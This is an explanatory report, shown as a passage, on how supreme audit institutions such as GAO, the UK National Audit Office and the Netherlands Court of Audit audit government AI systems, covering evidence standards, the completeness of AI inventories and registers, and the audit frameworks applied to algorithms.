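# Can national audit offices verify what governments claim about their AI systems?

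## What a performance audit is, and what governments claim about their AI

A national audit office, formally called a supreme audit institution, is a public body independent of the government that examines how the government spends public money and reports to the legislature. In the United States, this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. In the United Kingdom, it is the National Audit Office, whose head is an officer of the House of Commons rather than a civil servant. Audit offices in France, Spain and Morocco also have judicial powers to recover misused money (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*), but most can only report and recommend.

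The British office has around 1,100 staff. In 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), it certified 413 sets of accounts and published 61 reports on value for money. It also supported 57 sessions of the Committee of Public Accounts, the group of MPs who question officials about what the auditors found. In *The NAO's AI Strategy*, the office commits to giving independent assurance over how the bodies it audits use AI.

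The 413 certificates and the 61 reports come from two kinds of work. In a financial audit, auditors ask whether a body's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. In a performance audit (a value-for-money study, in British usage), they ask whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective, and whether it could be improved. *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), adds a third type, the compliance audit, in which auditors check whether a body followed the rules that bind it. An audit office can combine all three in one piece of work, and an audit of an AI purchase often needs at least two.

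Financial and performance audits also differ in who does the measuring. A ministry draws up its own accounts, and the financial auditor checks them. A performance auditor usually has no such statement to check, so they measure the programme directly. A government's announcement that its AI system is 90% accurate fits neither pattern well. The agency has already measured the system, as a ministry does with its accounts, but there are no rules for measuring accuracy as settled as those for accounting.

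Regulators have a different job from audit offices. A data protection authority, for example, enforces one body of law on everyone it covers, including companies, and can usually order changes or impose fines. An audit office examines how public money is spent, chooses its own subjects within its mandate, and may ask whether a lawful programme performed well. It does not question the legislature's policy decisions. If parliament has decided that a computer should screen benefit claims, auditors can ask whether the screening works and whether flaws in the law get in its way, but not whether parliament made the right decision.

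### The standards and their vocabulary

INTOSAI's auditing standard ISSAI 300, *Performance Audit Principles* (2019), defines economy as keeping the cost of resources down, efficiency as getting the most out of the resources available, and effectiveness as meeting the objectives set and achieving the intended results. For an AI system, these roughly correspond to the price of the licence, the number of cases staff clear with its help, and whether it does the job the agency bought it for. Accuracy, fairness and safety are not separate categories here, so auditors assess them as part of effectiveness or because a law or policy requires them.

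ISSAI 3000 turns the principles into requirements, and an audit office that adopts the standard must meet all of them. American auditors follow the "Yellow Book", formally GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). Its current edition applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. GAO requires auditors to be independent of the body they audit, including when a legislature orders the audit of an executive agency.

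State and provincial audit offices use these methods too. GAO wrote the Yellow Book for auditors of federal, state and local programmes, and the Montana Legislative Audit Division describes its fieldwork in the same terms, as a search for sufficient and appropriate evidence. Australia's equivalent standard, AUASB's *ASAE 3500* (2024), cites ISSAI 300 and ISSAI 3000. INTOSAI lets national offices rely on the work of state and provincial auditors if those auditors followed public-sector standards. A state auditor's success or failure in verifying a claim about an AI system is therefore evidence of whether the method works, although a national office may have different legal powers and more specialists.

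Audit criteria are the benchmarks auditors use to judge what they find. They may come from law, policy, good practice or the audited body's own targets.

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives its reader. INTOSAI recognises two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states positively that the audited body complied. Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest the body did not comply. Performance auditors rarely give a formal opinion at either level. They explain how they reached their conclusions from the evidence, and readers have to judge from that explanation how far to rely on the conclusions.

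A performance audit's findings must rest on sufficient and appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. It is appropriate if it is relevant (it bears on the question), valid (it measures what it is meant to measure) and reliable (other sources or repeated tests support it). A survey in which caseworkers praise an AI tool is relevant to whether the tool helps them, but it is not a valid measure of how often the tool is right, however many caseworkers reply.

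### From choice of subject to published report

Suppose a housing ministry uses an AI system to sort applications for rent support. The system sends some straight to payment and others to an official for extra checks. The ministry has told parliament that it tested the system for bias before launch and that the system treats applicants fairly.

Auditors begin by choosing a subject. Audit offices have far more possible topics than their staff can cover, so they weigh risk and materiality, which includes the number of people affected as well as the money at stake. INTOSAI's *The Performance Auditing Process* (2019), the guidance that accompanies ISSAI 3000, lists signs of higher risk, including IT systems, procurement, new activities, confusion about who is responsible, and a lack of reliable, independent information about results. Most government AI projects would show several of these signs.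 IDI's *Performance Audit Handbook* (2025), a manual from INTOSAI's development arm, separately covers topics for which several ministries share responsibility.

The next step is a design phase, or pre-study, which can take less than a month for a narrow topic and up to about three months for a broad one. The team checks whether the subject can be audited, which requires that criteria exist and that the auditors can get the evidence. If so, they write an overall question, split it into sub-questions, and give each one a criterion, a source of evidence and a method of analysis. For the housing ministry, the question might be whether the system treats applicants fairly. The criterion might come from equality law and the ministry's own policy, and the evidence might be the bias test and records of which applications the system held back.

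Setting criteria is often difficult. INTOSAI accepts that official goals may be vague, conflicting or missing, and tells auditors to proceed anyway, if necessary by asking experts what good performance would look like. Such problems are fairly common. GAO's *Federal Program Effectiveness*, for example, reports that related US programmes had not always defined goals or collected data on their own performance. Using the audited body's own targets is easier, but the body may have set them low to be sure of meeting them. Auditors discuss the criteria with the audited body, then decide for themselves. Several audit offices have written frameworks for AI systems, which supply some ready-made criteria.

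The auditors then begin fieldwork. How much they can see depends on their legal powers to obtain information and on what the ministry holds. They compare what they find with the criteria, and where the two differ, they look for the cause and the consequences. GAO's *Requirements* on evidence, from the Yellow Book, calls these elements criteria, condition, cause and effect. Performance evidence rarely settles a matter, and INTOSAI describes most of it as persuasive, meaning that it points towards a conclusion.

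Before publication, the ministry sees the draft findings and can comment on them. The auditors correct factual errors and record why they accepted or rejected other objections. The final report goes to the legislature and normally to the public. It must answer the audit questions or explain why the auditors could not. Later, the office checks whether the ministry has fixed the problems.

### What counts as evidence

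GAO sorts evidence into physical, documentary and testimonial types, and treats analysis as something auditors do to all three. INTOSAI counts analysis as a fourth type. In practice, auditors draw on five sources of evidence.

| Evidence | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as contracts and test reports | More reliable than spoken evidence; auditors can hold them against what officials tell them | Reliability varies with who wrote the document and why; copies count for less than originals |
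| Interviews and surveys | Help auditors interpret documents; many interviews carry more weight than one | Weak when people have an interest, know only part of the story or cannot speak freely; surveys yield self-reported information |
| Data analysis | A statistical sample supports estimates for a whole population | Depends on the records, which auditors must check for completeness and accuracy even when they extract the data themselves |
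| Observation and inspection | More reliable than indirect evidence | Covers only what the auditor was there to see |
| Tests by the auditor, such as repeating a calculation or running an experiment | Data that auditors produce themselves are usually the most reliable | Cost and feasibility may force the auditor to settle for second best |

The table follows INTOSAI and GAO, which agree closely. Only the limit on observation comes from neither body, and it is common sense. INTOSAI and GAO also both rank evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased outsider above evidence from the audited body's management. GAO adds that these comparisons help auditors judge evidence but do not by themselves settle whether it is good enough.

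The accuracy figures that governments publish for their AI often fall near the bottom of this ranking because they begin as self-attestation, a statement by the supplier or the agency that it meets a requirement, with no supporting evidence. Auditors may still use such a figure, but GAO requires them to find out what officials did to make sure it was reliable. They may then need to test the officials' procedures, test the figure directly or look for corroboration elsewhere. Management can also sign a statement that its information is accurate and complete. This makes management responsible for the information but doesn't provide independent evidence that it is correct.

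### Six kinds of claim

Governments say many things about their AI systems, and nearly all of them fall under one of six heads.

- The system exists and appears on an official list. US federal agencies' AI inventories for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries.
- The government bought it properly. The US General Services Administration announced in August 2025 that agencies could buy ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through its standing purchasing schedule, on terms negotiated in advance.
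- It saves money, or staff time that is worth money. The UK government reported in 2025 that civil servants in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved an average of 26 minutes a day.
- It is accurate. The UK Home Office said in 2018 that a new tool could detect 94% of Islamic State propaganda videos.
- It is fair. The UK Department for Work and Pensions said in 2024 that a model for spotting fraud in benefit advances raised no immediate concerns of discrimination.
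- It is safe. When the UK government widened its trial of a GOV.UK chatbot in 2024, it pointed to new guardrails to stop the chatbot answering questions it should not.

Including these claims here implies nothing about whether they are true. The Home Office gave a number that someone could in principle check against a fresh set of videos, while the statement about guardrails is only that engineers installed something. It doesn't cover how often unsuitable answers still get through.

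### Process claims and result claims

A process claim is a claim that somebody took a step, such as testing for bias, holding a competition between suppliers or installing a filter. A result claim is about what the system does: it wrongly flags applicants from different groups equally often, or it gets nine answers in ten right. INTOSAI draws a similar line between system-oriented audits, which examine whether management systems function properly, and result-oriented audits, which examine whether a programme achieved what it was supposed to. ("System" here means the management arrangements, not the software.)

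The housing ministry made one claim of each kind. Auditors ask for the bias test and receive a report signed by a director and dated two months before launch. The analyst who ran the test describes it consistently when interviewed, and the dates on the original files match. The evidence is good and consistent, and the ministry did test its system for bias before launch.

The auditors then read the test. The analyst had run the system on 400 old applications and counted how often it sent people for extra checks. Only nine of the applications came from disabled people. The system sent two of those nine for checks, or 22%, and 60 of the other 391, or 15%. If it had sent one disabled applicant instead of two, the rate would have been 11%, lower than the rate for everyone else. The supplier has also updated the system twice since then, and nobody has repeated the test. So neither the ministry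 nor the auditors know whether the system treats disabled applicants fairly. The audit report should say both that the bias test was done and that it doesn't settle whether the system is fair. A minister who quotes only the first finding, that independent auditors confirmed the bias testing, would be saying something true but misleading.

The standards allow an audit to drift from the second kind of question to the first. When evidence has serious limitations, GAO allows auditors to seek corroboration, disclose the weakness, report it as a finding, or redefine the audit's objectives so that they no longer need the evidence. INTOSAI likewise allows auditors to reformulate their questions to fit the evidence they obtained. This is sensible, since the alternative is to publish conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. But auditors who set out to determine whether a system is fair can end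 up reporting whether the ministry had a procedure for checking fairness instead, and the published report may still look complete.

Process evidence can be enough to show that a government's claim is unsupported. If the ministry had never run a bias test, auditors could establish without examining the software that its assurance to parliament had no basis. INTOSAI says explicitly that missing data can itself be a finding. Such a finding shows that the ministry does not know whether its system is fair, not that the system is unfair. Good procedures also make a good result more likely. GAO and INTOSAI both treat information as more reliable when it comes from a body with effective internal controls, the rules and checks that keep its work on track. But how much a bias test raises the likelihood of a fair system depends on the quality of the test, and auditors have to look at the result to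 judge that.

The performance audit method also does not limit auditors to examining process. GAO expects some audits to aim to verify specific figures an agency has presented, and suggests using statistical sampling to do so. The obstacles for audit offices have been mostly practical. Genaro-Moya and colleagues list scarce experience, staff without the right skills and a shortage of manuals. They also observe that some offices' first published reports on AI covered government strategies and frameworks rather than particular systems.

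These difficulties affect some of the six kinds of claim more than others. Whether officials followed the purchasing rules is largely a process question, and contracts and tender files can answer much of it. Checking a claim of savings requires a believable account of what the work would have cost without the system. Claims about accuracy, fairness and safety are the hardest to check, because someone has to compare what the system does with what it should have done. The claim that a system exists looks the easiest, since an auditor can ask to see the system. But a government that publishes an official list of systems is also claiming that the list is complete, which is a result claim and much harder to check.

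## Checking whether official lists of AI systems are complete

Auditors cannot examine a system they don't know about, so an audit of government AI usually starts with a list of systems. Many governments now publish one. The United States calls its list an AI inventory, while the Netherlands and the UK have public registers.

In the United States, an executive order in December 2020 required federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. Two years later, Congress put this requirement into law and required agencies to publish their lists. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the detailed rules, now requires agencies to update them at least once a year, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of generative AI in federal agencies. The Department of Defense is exempt from some of these requirements.

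Each entry describes a "use case", an application of AI to a particular need, and must give its expected benefits, its stage of development and, if it is in operation, its start date. Agencies must also decide whether each use is "high-impact", which broadly means that its output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. They can leave some uses out of the public version, including some common commercial products, certain research projects and sensitive law enforcement tools.

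The Dutch Algorithm Register opened in 2022. It covers algorithms in general, including those that follow fixed rules, and both municipalities and ministries use it. The entry form has fields for the algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data, risks and human oversight. No Dutch law requires an entry, and in September 2025 the responsible minister told parliament that it was too early for such a law (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Ministries had instead agreed to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. According to an earlier letter (Tweede Kamer, 2025), they should first list all their algorithms internally, then classify them by risk and decide which ones to register. A system can therefore be left out of the register at either step.

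The UK's register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024 under government policy rather than law. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record has a short summary in plain language and a longer section on who owns the tool, how it fits into decisions, what data it uses and what the risks are.

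### Testing a list in two directions

A list of AI systems can include a false entry or omit a system, and auditors need a different test for each error. Suppose the housing ministry from the earlier example publishes a list of 40 systems.

To test the entries, auditors work from the list to the systems. They first look for blank fields, duplicates and impossible dates. Then they choose some entries, or all 40, and ask to see each system, its technical documents and the person responsible for it. If the rent-support tool is listed as used by one office since March, the contract and computer logs should match that. Auditors also check whether an entry covers one system or several.

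To look for missing systems, they work in the opposite direction:

1. They collect records that people made for other purposes, such as contracts, budgets, software licences, privacy assessments and earlier audit reports.
2. They search these records for signs of AI and ask staff what software they use.
3. They look for each system they find on the ministry's list.
4. If it isn't there, they check whether it counts as AI and whether the rules exempt it. If it should be on the list, they find out why nobody added it.

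The second test is harder because no record shows which systems were left off the list. An auditor can finish the first test by checking all 40 entries, but there is no clear point at which to stop looking for missing systems. Sampling can give a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose the ministry has 2,000 software contracts and the auditors read 100 of them, chosen at random. If four involve AI systems that should be on the list but aren't, the best estimate is 80 such contracts in total, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values compatible with the sample) of about 20 to 200. If the auditors find none, there could still be around 70.

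An auditor who finds one AI system missing from an official list has shown that the list is incomplete, but finding none missing in a sample of contracts doesn't prove that it is complete. A search of contracts will also miss tools that a ministry's own analysts built and AI that a supplier never mentioned.

### What auditors found when they checked the entries

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, about 200 of them already in operation, and three said they had none. GAO compared the entries with the official instructions and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories. Some entries did not give the stage of development, for example, and two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. This comparison measured how well agencies filled in the form,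 but it does not establish how many systems they left out or whether the three agencies that reported none really had none.

Two years later, GAO compared the 2023 and 2024 inventories of 11 agencies. The number of listed AI uses had risen from 571 to 1,110, and the number involving generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, had risen from 32 to 282. To count the generative AI uses, GAO picked out likely entries from their names and summaries and asked the agencies to confirm them. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so GAO used its own classification of that department's entries.

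GAO found duplicates and empty fields in these inventories too, but judged them reliable enough for a general overview. That seems fair, since a few duplicates would not change the conclusion that reported use had roughly doubled. Changes in the rules may matter more. The totals for the Department of Energy and NASA fell between the two years, and officials attributed this to a clearer definition of research and development, some of which agencies can leave out.

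The most detailed test so far is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), which examined the internal AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, and GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, nearly 10% had no status or stage of development listed, and at least 10% were missing some of the business units involved.

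The benefits were missing partly because the form asked for purpose and benefits in the same box. The IRS had also suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, and officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. Accepting partial entries is reasonable if the priority is to find out what exists, but it makes a later audit of results harder, because auditors will have no original statement of what the system was supposed to achieve.

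GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had developed a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units later started using it to choose returns for enforcement audits. The IRS put all of this in one entry because the goal was similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each setting could have its own risks and benefits. GAO's approach makes the list longer but more useful to an auditor, because a model that works well on one group of taxpayers may work badly on another.

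### What auditors found when they looked for missing systems

GAO looked for omissions from the IRS's AI inventory by reviewing documents and its own earlier audits, and by interviewing officials whose systems might be missing. In one of those audits, GAO had already found that the inventory left out the AI, including biometric identification, that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The inventory also left out several contracted tools that gathered online information to help the Criminal Investigation unit build criminal cases.

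The unit's officials gave two reasons. They had found OMB's instructions on commercial tools unclear, and they thought listing the tools might reveal information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses. GAO suggested putting a brief description of sensitive tools in the main internal inventory and keeping the details in a separate one.

About 80% of the listed uses involved a contract in some way, so contracts were an obvious place to look for unlisted ones. But by May 2025 the procurement office had not tried to review the agency's existing contracts, and an official said that thousands of documents remained unexamined. Staff pointed out that a keyword search could miss AI because contracts usually describe the result the agency wants, not the technology that will produce it, but an official who had tried such a search thought it was feasible. The IRS also had contract-management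 software with an AI search function, which was listed in the inventory. GAO could give examples of missing systems but could not estimate how many there were, because that would have required a systematic search.

The start dates in the inventory provide an easy way to check whether earlier lists were complete. The IRS reported 10 uses in August 2022, but 43 uses that had started before then did not appear in its inventory until 2023 or later. Some may not have counted as AI under the 2022 rules, because the definition has changed several times. Even so, the first list probably missed most of the agency's AI uses at the time. This check can't find uses that are still missing from the inventory.

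The public sees much less than GAO did. Of the 126 uses in the June total, the IRS had marked 65 as sensitive or as exempt research, which left 61 that it could publish. Only 25 of those appeared in the public inventory of January 2026. Officials told GAO that some of the others were missing because the responsible units or the Treasury had asked to withhold them. Many of the omissions were lawful, but an auditor who started from the public inventory would have found only about a fifth of the June total.

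A second GAO report with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), found that the Small Business Administration had not released a public AI inventory until March 2026, more than five years after the original executive order. Officials could not determine why there had been no earlier ones, and cited staff turnover and a lack of documentation. The agency did have AI to report, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. It had used machine learning against fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, and an internal list from 2024 had 21 uses. By March 2025, the agency had shut down or paused some of the 21 and had never launched the rest.

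This failure was easy to prove because auditors only had to look for a document that the law required. But it shows how much evidence can be lost when an agency doesn't keep records. If nobody wrote down what a system did or why the agency dropped it, auditors may not be able to find out later by interviewing people who weren't there.

### Asking agencies to describe themselves

An audit office that doesn't trust the official list can make its own by sending every agency a questionnaire. This is much faster than searching contracts and covers the whole government. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2024 with 70 public bodies, which all replied and reported a total of 433 AI systems.

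The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), divides the 433 systems into 167 current experiments, 141 systems that had ended, 120 in use and five of unknown status. Only 22 of the 433, or 5%, were in the Algorithm Register, so someone who relied on the register in 2024 would have had little idea of what the government was using or trying out. The omissions do not show that the government had broken its own rules, because the total includes experiments and discontinued systems, not every system has to be in the register, and the deadline for those that do was still more than a year away.

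The Court of Audit also asked how the bodies would classify their systems under the EU's AI Act. For the 287 systems in use or under trial, the answers were:

| Risk category | Systems |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 155 |
| Limited | 60 |
| High | 30 |
| Unknown | 42 |

The Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and no further obligations for minimal-risk ones. The Algemene Rekenkamer concluded that public bodies have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, but it did not show that any had done so for this reason. Three bodies put fingerprint-matching systems in three different categories, but the Algemene Rekenkamer notes that they may have used the systems for different purposes, which can change the category. Because the risk category helps determine which systems ministries must include in the register, an auditor looking for missing systems should look closely at those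 an agency has classified as low risk.

The survey's weakness is that the bodies reported on themselves. The Court says it did not check whether the answers were correct or complete, although it did contact bodies that left fields blank. A full response doesn't solve this, because a body may not know what systems it has. Several bodies said in interviews that they weren't sure whether they were using systems that the AI Act prohibits. One worried about bringing in AI without knowing it, because suppliers were increasingly adding it to ordinary IT systems.

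The bodies also seem to have understood the question differently, even though the Court had given them all the same definition. One listed antivirus software as an AI system, while 14 others, which presumably have antivirus software too, said they had no experience with AI. A standard definition evidently isn't enough to make the answers comparable.

*Use of artificial intelligence in government*, published by the UK's National Audit Office in March 2024, reports a similar survey. Of the 87 bodies that responded, 32 said they had deployed AI, and around 70% were piloting or planning it. These figures have the same limits as the Dutch ones. They are good evidence of what officials knew about and were willing to report in late 2023, but they probably understate how much AI the organisations were using, unless many respondents counted ordinary software as AI.

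Auditors could make such surveys much stronger without checking every answer. They could choose ten bodies at random, including some that reported no AI, and search their contracts and software licences. If they found twice as many systems as those bodies had reported, readers would know roughly how far to trust the other answers.

### Longer lists, and AI in ordinary office software

The US and Dutch lists have grown quickly. FedScoop reported that US agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, up 70% on the year before. The Dutch register grew from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to the minister's letter in Tweede Kamer. The UK's register was much smaller, with 33 records in January 2025, according to the Committee of Public Accounts.

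A longer list isn't necessarily more complete, because the number of systems is growing too. Measuring completeness requires the total number of systems, which nobody knows. The Dutch transparency group Open State has tried to estimate it, and its *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) put the share of high-impact government algorithms in the register at only 2% after two years. That percentage depends on the estimated total, but even if the true total were ten times smaller, four-fifths of the algorithms would still be missing.

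The Dutch government has since asked its internal auditors to test the register's quality and completeness. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026), an article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for local government, reported that entries were incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot.

Some systems remain unlisted even after auditors have found them. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits service has used an algorithm to identify parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. The Court of Audit criticised the algorithm in May 2025, partly because fraud investigators could read the notes that advisers made while helping parents. In December 2026 the service was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd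 algoritme* (2026). The finance ministry had planned to register the service's algorithms during 2026.

AI in ordinary office software poses a more basic problem for any list. When a supplier adds an AI assistant to a word processor in a routine update, the agency may not sign a new contract or approve a new project, so the records auditors normally search may not mention it. OMB has told US agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI where appropriate. This should help with new contracts, but it relies on suppliers to report accurately.

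Even a complete list of AI products would leave out much of how staff use them. One licence for a general-purpose assistant can cover thousands of staff, who may use it to tidy up emails, summarise medical evidence or draft reasons for refusing a claim. American agencies can leave some common commercial products off their public lists, and the Dutch survey excluded AI that officials used on their own initiative, such as ChatGPT on a personal account. These exclusions keep the lists manageable, but if a housing official decides applications from an assistant's summaries, the assistant may affect applicants as much as a purpose-built system would.

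It is probably impossible to list every government use of AI, and a list that tried would be too long to be useful. A more realistic aim is a complete list of the AI that influences important decisions about people. Auditors could check such a list by taking, say, 50 refused applications for rent support and tracing what software handled each one and what the official saw before deciding. If an AI assistant had summarised 20 of the applications and the ministry's list did not mention it, the auditors would have found a gap that a search of contracts would probably miss. This method works only if the software keeps a record of its use, or if officials remember using it and are willing to say so.

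## Setting the tests and checking the controls around a system

Once auditors know which systems exist, they need criteria to judge them by. Governments often promise to use AI responsibly, but auditors can't test that promise as it stands, because two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether the government uses it responsibly.

Auditors deal with this by breaking the promise into smaller requirements until they reach something they can check. Suppose the housing ministry has promised to use its rent-support tool responsibly. Most people would agree that this includes respecting applicants' privacy. In the European Union, data protection law makes part of this more specific by requiring organisations to use only the personal data they need for their purpose. The auditors can then ask which facts about applicants the tool uses and why it needs each one.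 They also decide what evidence would satisfy them, perhaps a list of data fields with a written reason for each. If the tool uses applicants' place of birth and nobody can explain why, the auditors can report that as a finding.

Some of these criteria are more binding than others. A ministry that never carried out a legally required assessment of privacy risks has broken the law. If it never set a target for the tool's accuracy, that may only be bad management, and officials can fairly reply that nobody told them to set one. A good audit report makes clear which kind of failing it describes.

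### When the government has no standard of its own

In *Understanding algorithms*, an audit from January 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the government had no adequate quality requirements for algorithms and that ministries did not even use the same terms for them. The auditors had asked every ministry for examples, received many dozens, most of them fairly simple, and studied three in detail. Parliament and the press were already paying attention to the issue. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in INTOSAI's journal, debate had grown after a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, breached European law.

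The Court of Audit therefore wrote its own framework, with help from experts inside and outside central government, and invited ministries to use it when they developed new algorithms.

GAO was in a similar position. The December 2020 executive order that required AI inventories also set out nine principles for federal AI, including that it should be lawful, accurate and regularly monitored. But there was little information on how agencies would apply such principles in a way that outsiders could audit. GAO brought together experts from government, industry and nonprofits, reviewed the literature, and asked programme officials and specialists to validate the practices it had identified.

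An agency might object that auditors write the rules they judge it by. The Dutch auditors reduced this problem by consulting the bodies they would later audit and by publishing the framework a year before they applied it widely. Much of the framework also rests on existing law. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two of the Dutch auditors, report in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* that other Dutch guidelines for public bodies and companies now build on the framework. This makes expectations more consistent, but if the framework omits something important, agencies and auditors are both likely to miss it.

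### Three frameworks and the evidence they call for

GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in June 2021. It contains 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions for auditors to ask and evidence to collect. To check that an agency has dealt with privacy, for example, they collect its security plans and privacy assessments, look at whether officials promptly corrected the problems these documents revealed, and interview the people responsible.

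The Dutch framework, also from 2021, covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics. General IT controls are safeguards for any computer system, such as backups, limits on who can log in and records of changes. The framework applies both to simple systems that follow fixed rules and to machine learning systems, which derive their rules from data.

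The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint white paper on machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It draws on pilot audits of AI, earlier audits of software projects and scientific research, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's audit office. The UK's National Audit Office now offers a newer AI auditing catalogue, produced with the same four partners and Brazil. The catalogue covers a system's whole life, from governance and data through testing before launch to changes and monitoring afterwards.

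| Framework | What auditors examine | Evidence they use |
|---|---|---|
| GAO (2021) | Governance, data, performance and monitoring | Documents, interviews, samples of training data, and test cases that auditors run through the model |
| Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) | Governance, model and data, privacy, IT controls and ethics | Documents from the audited body, and interviews |
| Joint white paper (2020, updated 2023) | Project management, data, model development and fairness | Documents and code, attempts to reproduce the model, and comparisons with other models |

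The frameworks cover much of the same material but differ in how far auditors should go beyond what they are told. Under GAO's procedures for testing a system's components, auditors collect the model and its code and run test cases through it. For the system as a whole, they rely more on the agency's own tests. They review how the agency tested the system, look at the data and interview the technical staff. Auditors who rerun only the model would not notice that a model that works well in isolation can still give bad results in use, for instance because the software around it feeds it out-of-date incomes.

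The white paper's approach can also involve technical work. Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that an auditor with enough expertise can check whether a model's documentation is good enough to reproduce it, or train other models to see whether the agency chose a sensible one. Beckstrom doesn't think every audit needs such skills. Auditors can learn a lot by asking whether the project had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model after the consultants leave.

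Auditors can also find some technical errors by reading documents. If developers tested a model on the same data they used to build it, their accuracy figure is probably too high, because the model may have learned peculiarities of those cases. An auditor can check for this by asking where the test data came from.

### One requirement in all three

Monitoring, which requires the ministry to keep checking whether the rent-support tool works, is a useful requirement to compare because an AI system can get worse after launch even if nobody changes it. For example, applicants' circumstances may change, so that patterns the tool learned from old applications no longer hold.

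Under GAO's framework, the ministry needs a plan for regular monitoring. How often it checks should depend on the use, with more frequent checks where mistakes do more harm. GAO's example is phishing detection, which needs closer monitoring than recognising objects in pictures because criminals change their methods to avoid detection. The ministry should also decide how much drift it will accept. Drift is a change in the incoming data, or in the relationship between the data and what the model predicts. The ministry should record what the monitoring found and what staff did about it.

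The Dutch framework treats monitoring as part of governance. Auditors read documents, interview officials and rate this control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after taking the controls into account. If a control is ineffective, they rate the residual risk as high, although they may lower the rating if the context or other safeguards justify it. Finally, they decide whether the algorithm meets the framework's requirements and, if it does not, how strongly to criticise the minister.

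On the same requirement, Beckstrom's account of the white paper is that the developers should document how the ministry will maintain the model in use, and that staff must be available to maintain it. The newer catalogue has a separate stage for monitoring in live operation.

Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combined questions from the white paper and the Dutch framework in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* to examine four government AI systems. Its auditors ask whether officials regularly monitor an algorithm, at least for availability, performance, safety and compliance with the law, and separately whether they monitor its output. They also check whether officials have planned time and staff for monitoring and retraining the model. Each answer is rated low, medium or high.

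The housing ministry could do fairly well on monitoring and still learn little about whether its tool works. Suppose it has a plan, a budget and a complete set of monthly reports on how often the tool was available, how quickly it ran and how many applications it held back for checks. Unless someone records how many of the held-back applications contained errors, officials can't tell from the reports whether the tool is picking the right ones. All three frameworks give auditors a reason to ask about this, but an auditor who only confirms that monitoring takes place could miss the gap.

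Scoring can hide the same problem. Riksrevisjonen gives each requirement 0, 0.5 or 1 and reports a percentage for each ethical principle. Robustness and security has around 16 questions, three of which apply only to systems bought from suppliers. Of the remaining questions, one is whether the system has achieved its intended purposes, while others concern passwords, backups and similar matters. A system the ministry built itself could therefore fail the question about its purposes and still score over 90% for robustness and security. Riksrevisjonen recognises that some requirements matter less for some systems, so it calls the result an "activity level". But a reader who sees only a high percentage may think the system works well.

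### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied its framework to nine algorithms at nine government organisations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the auditors chose algorithms already in use that could seriously affect people or businesses and were most likely to be used carelessly. They also wanted a mix of simple and complex algorithms from different areas of government. One helped send traffic fines to the right address. Another, much like the housing ministry's tool, approved straightforward applications for rent allowance and passed unclear ones to an official.

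Three of the nine Dutch government algorithms that the auditors examined met all the basic requirements. The auditors had looked for high-risk algorithms, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The most common weakness was poor access control, which has little to do with AI. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so someone without permission could corrupt or leak personal data. Poor access control also weakens an organisation's other evidence, because an auditor can't be sure that nobody altered the records behind an accuracy figure.

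The police, the justice ministry's migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data each fell short on several counts. The last two had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with their suppliers who was responsible for what. The identity office also could not independently verify its algorithm for checking passport photographs.

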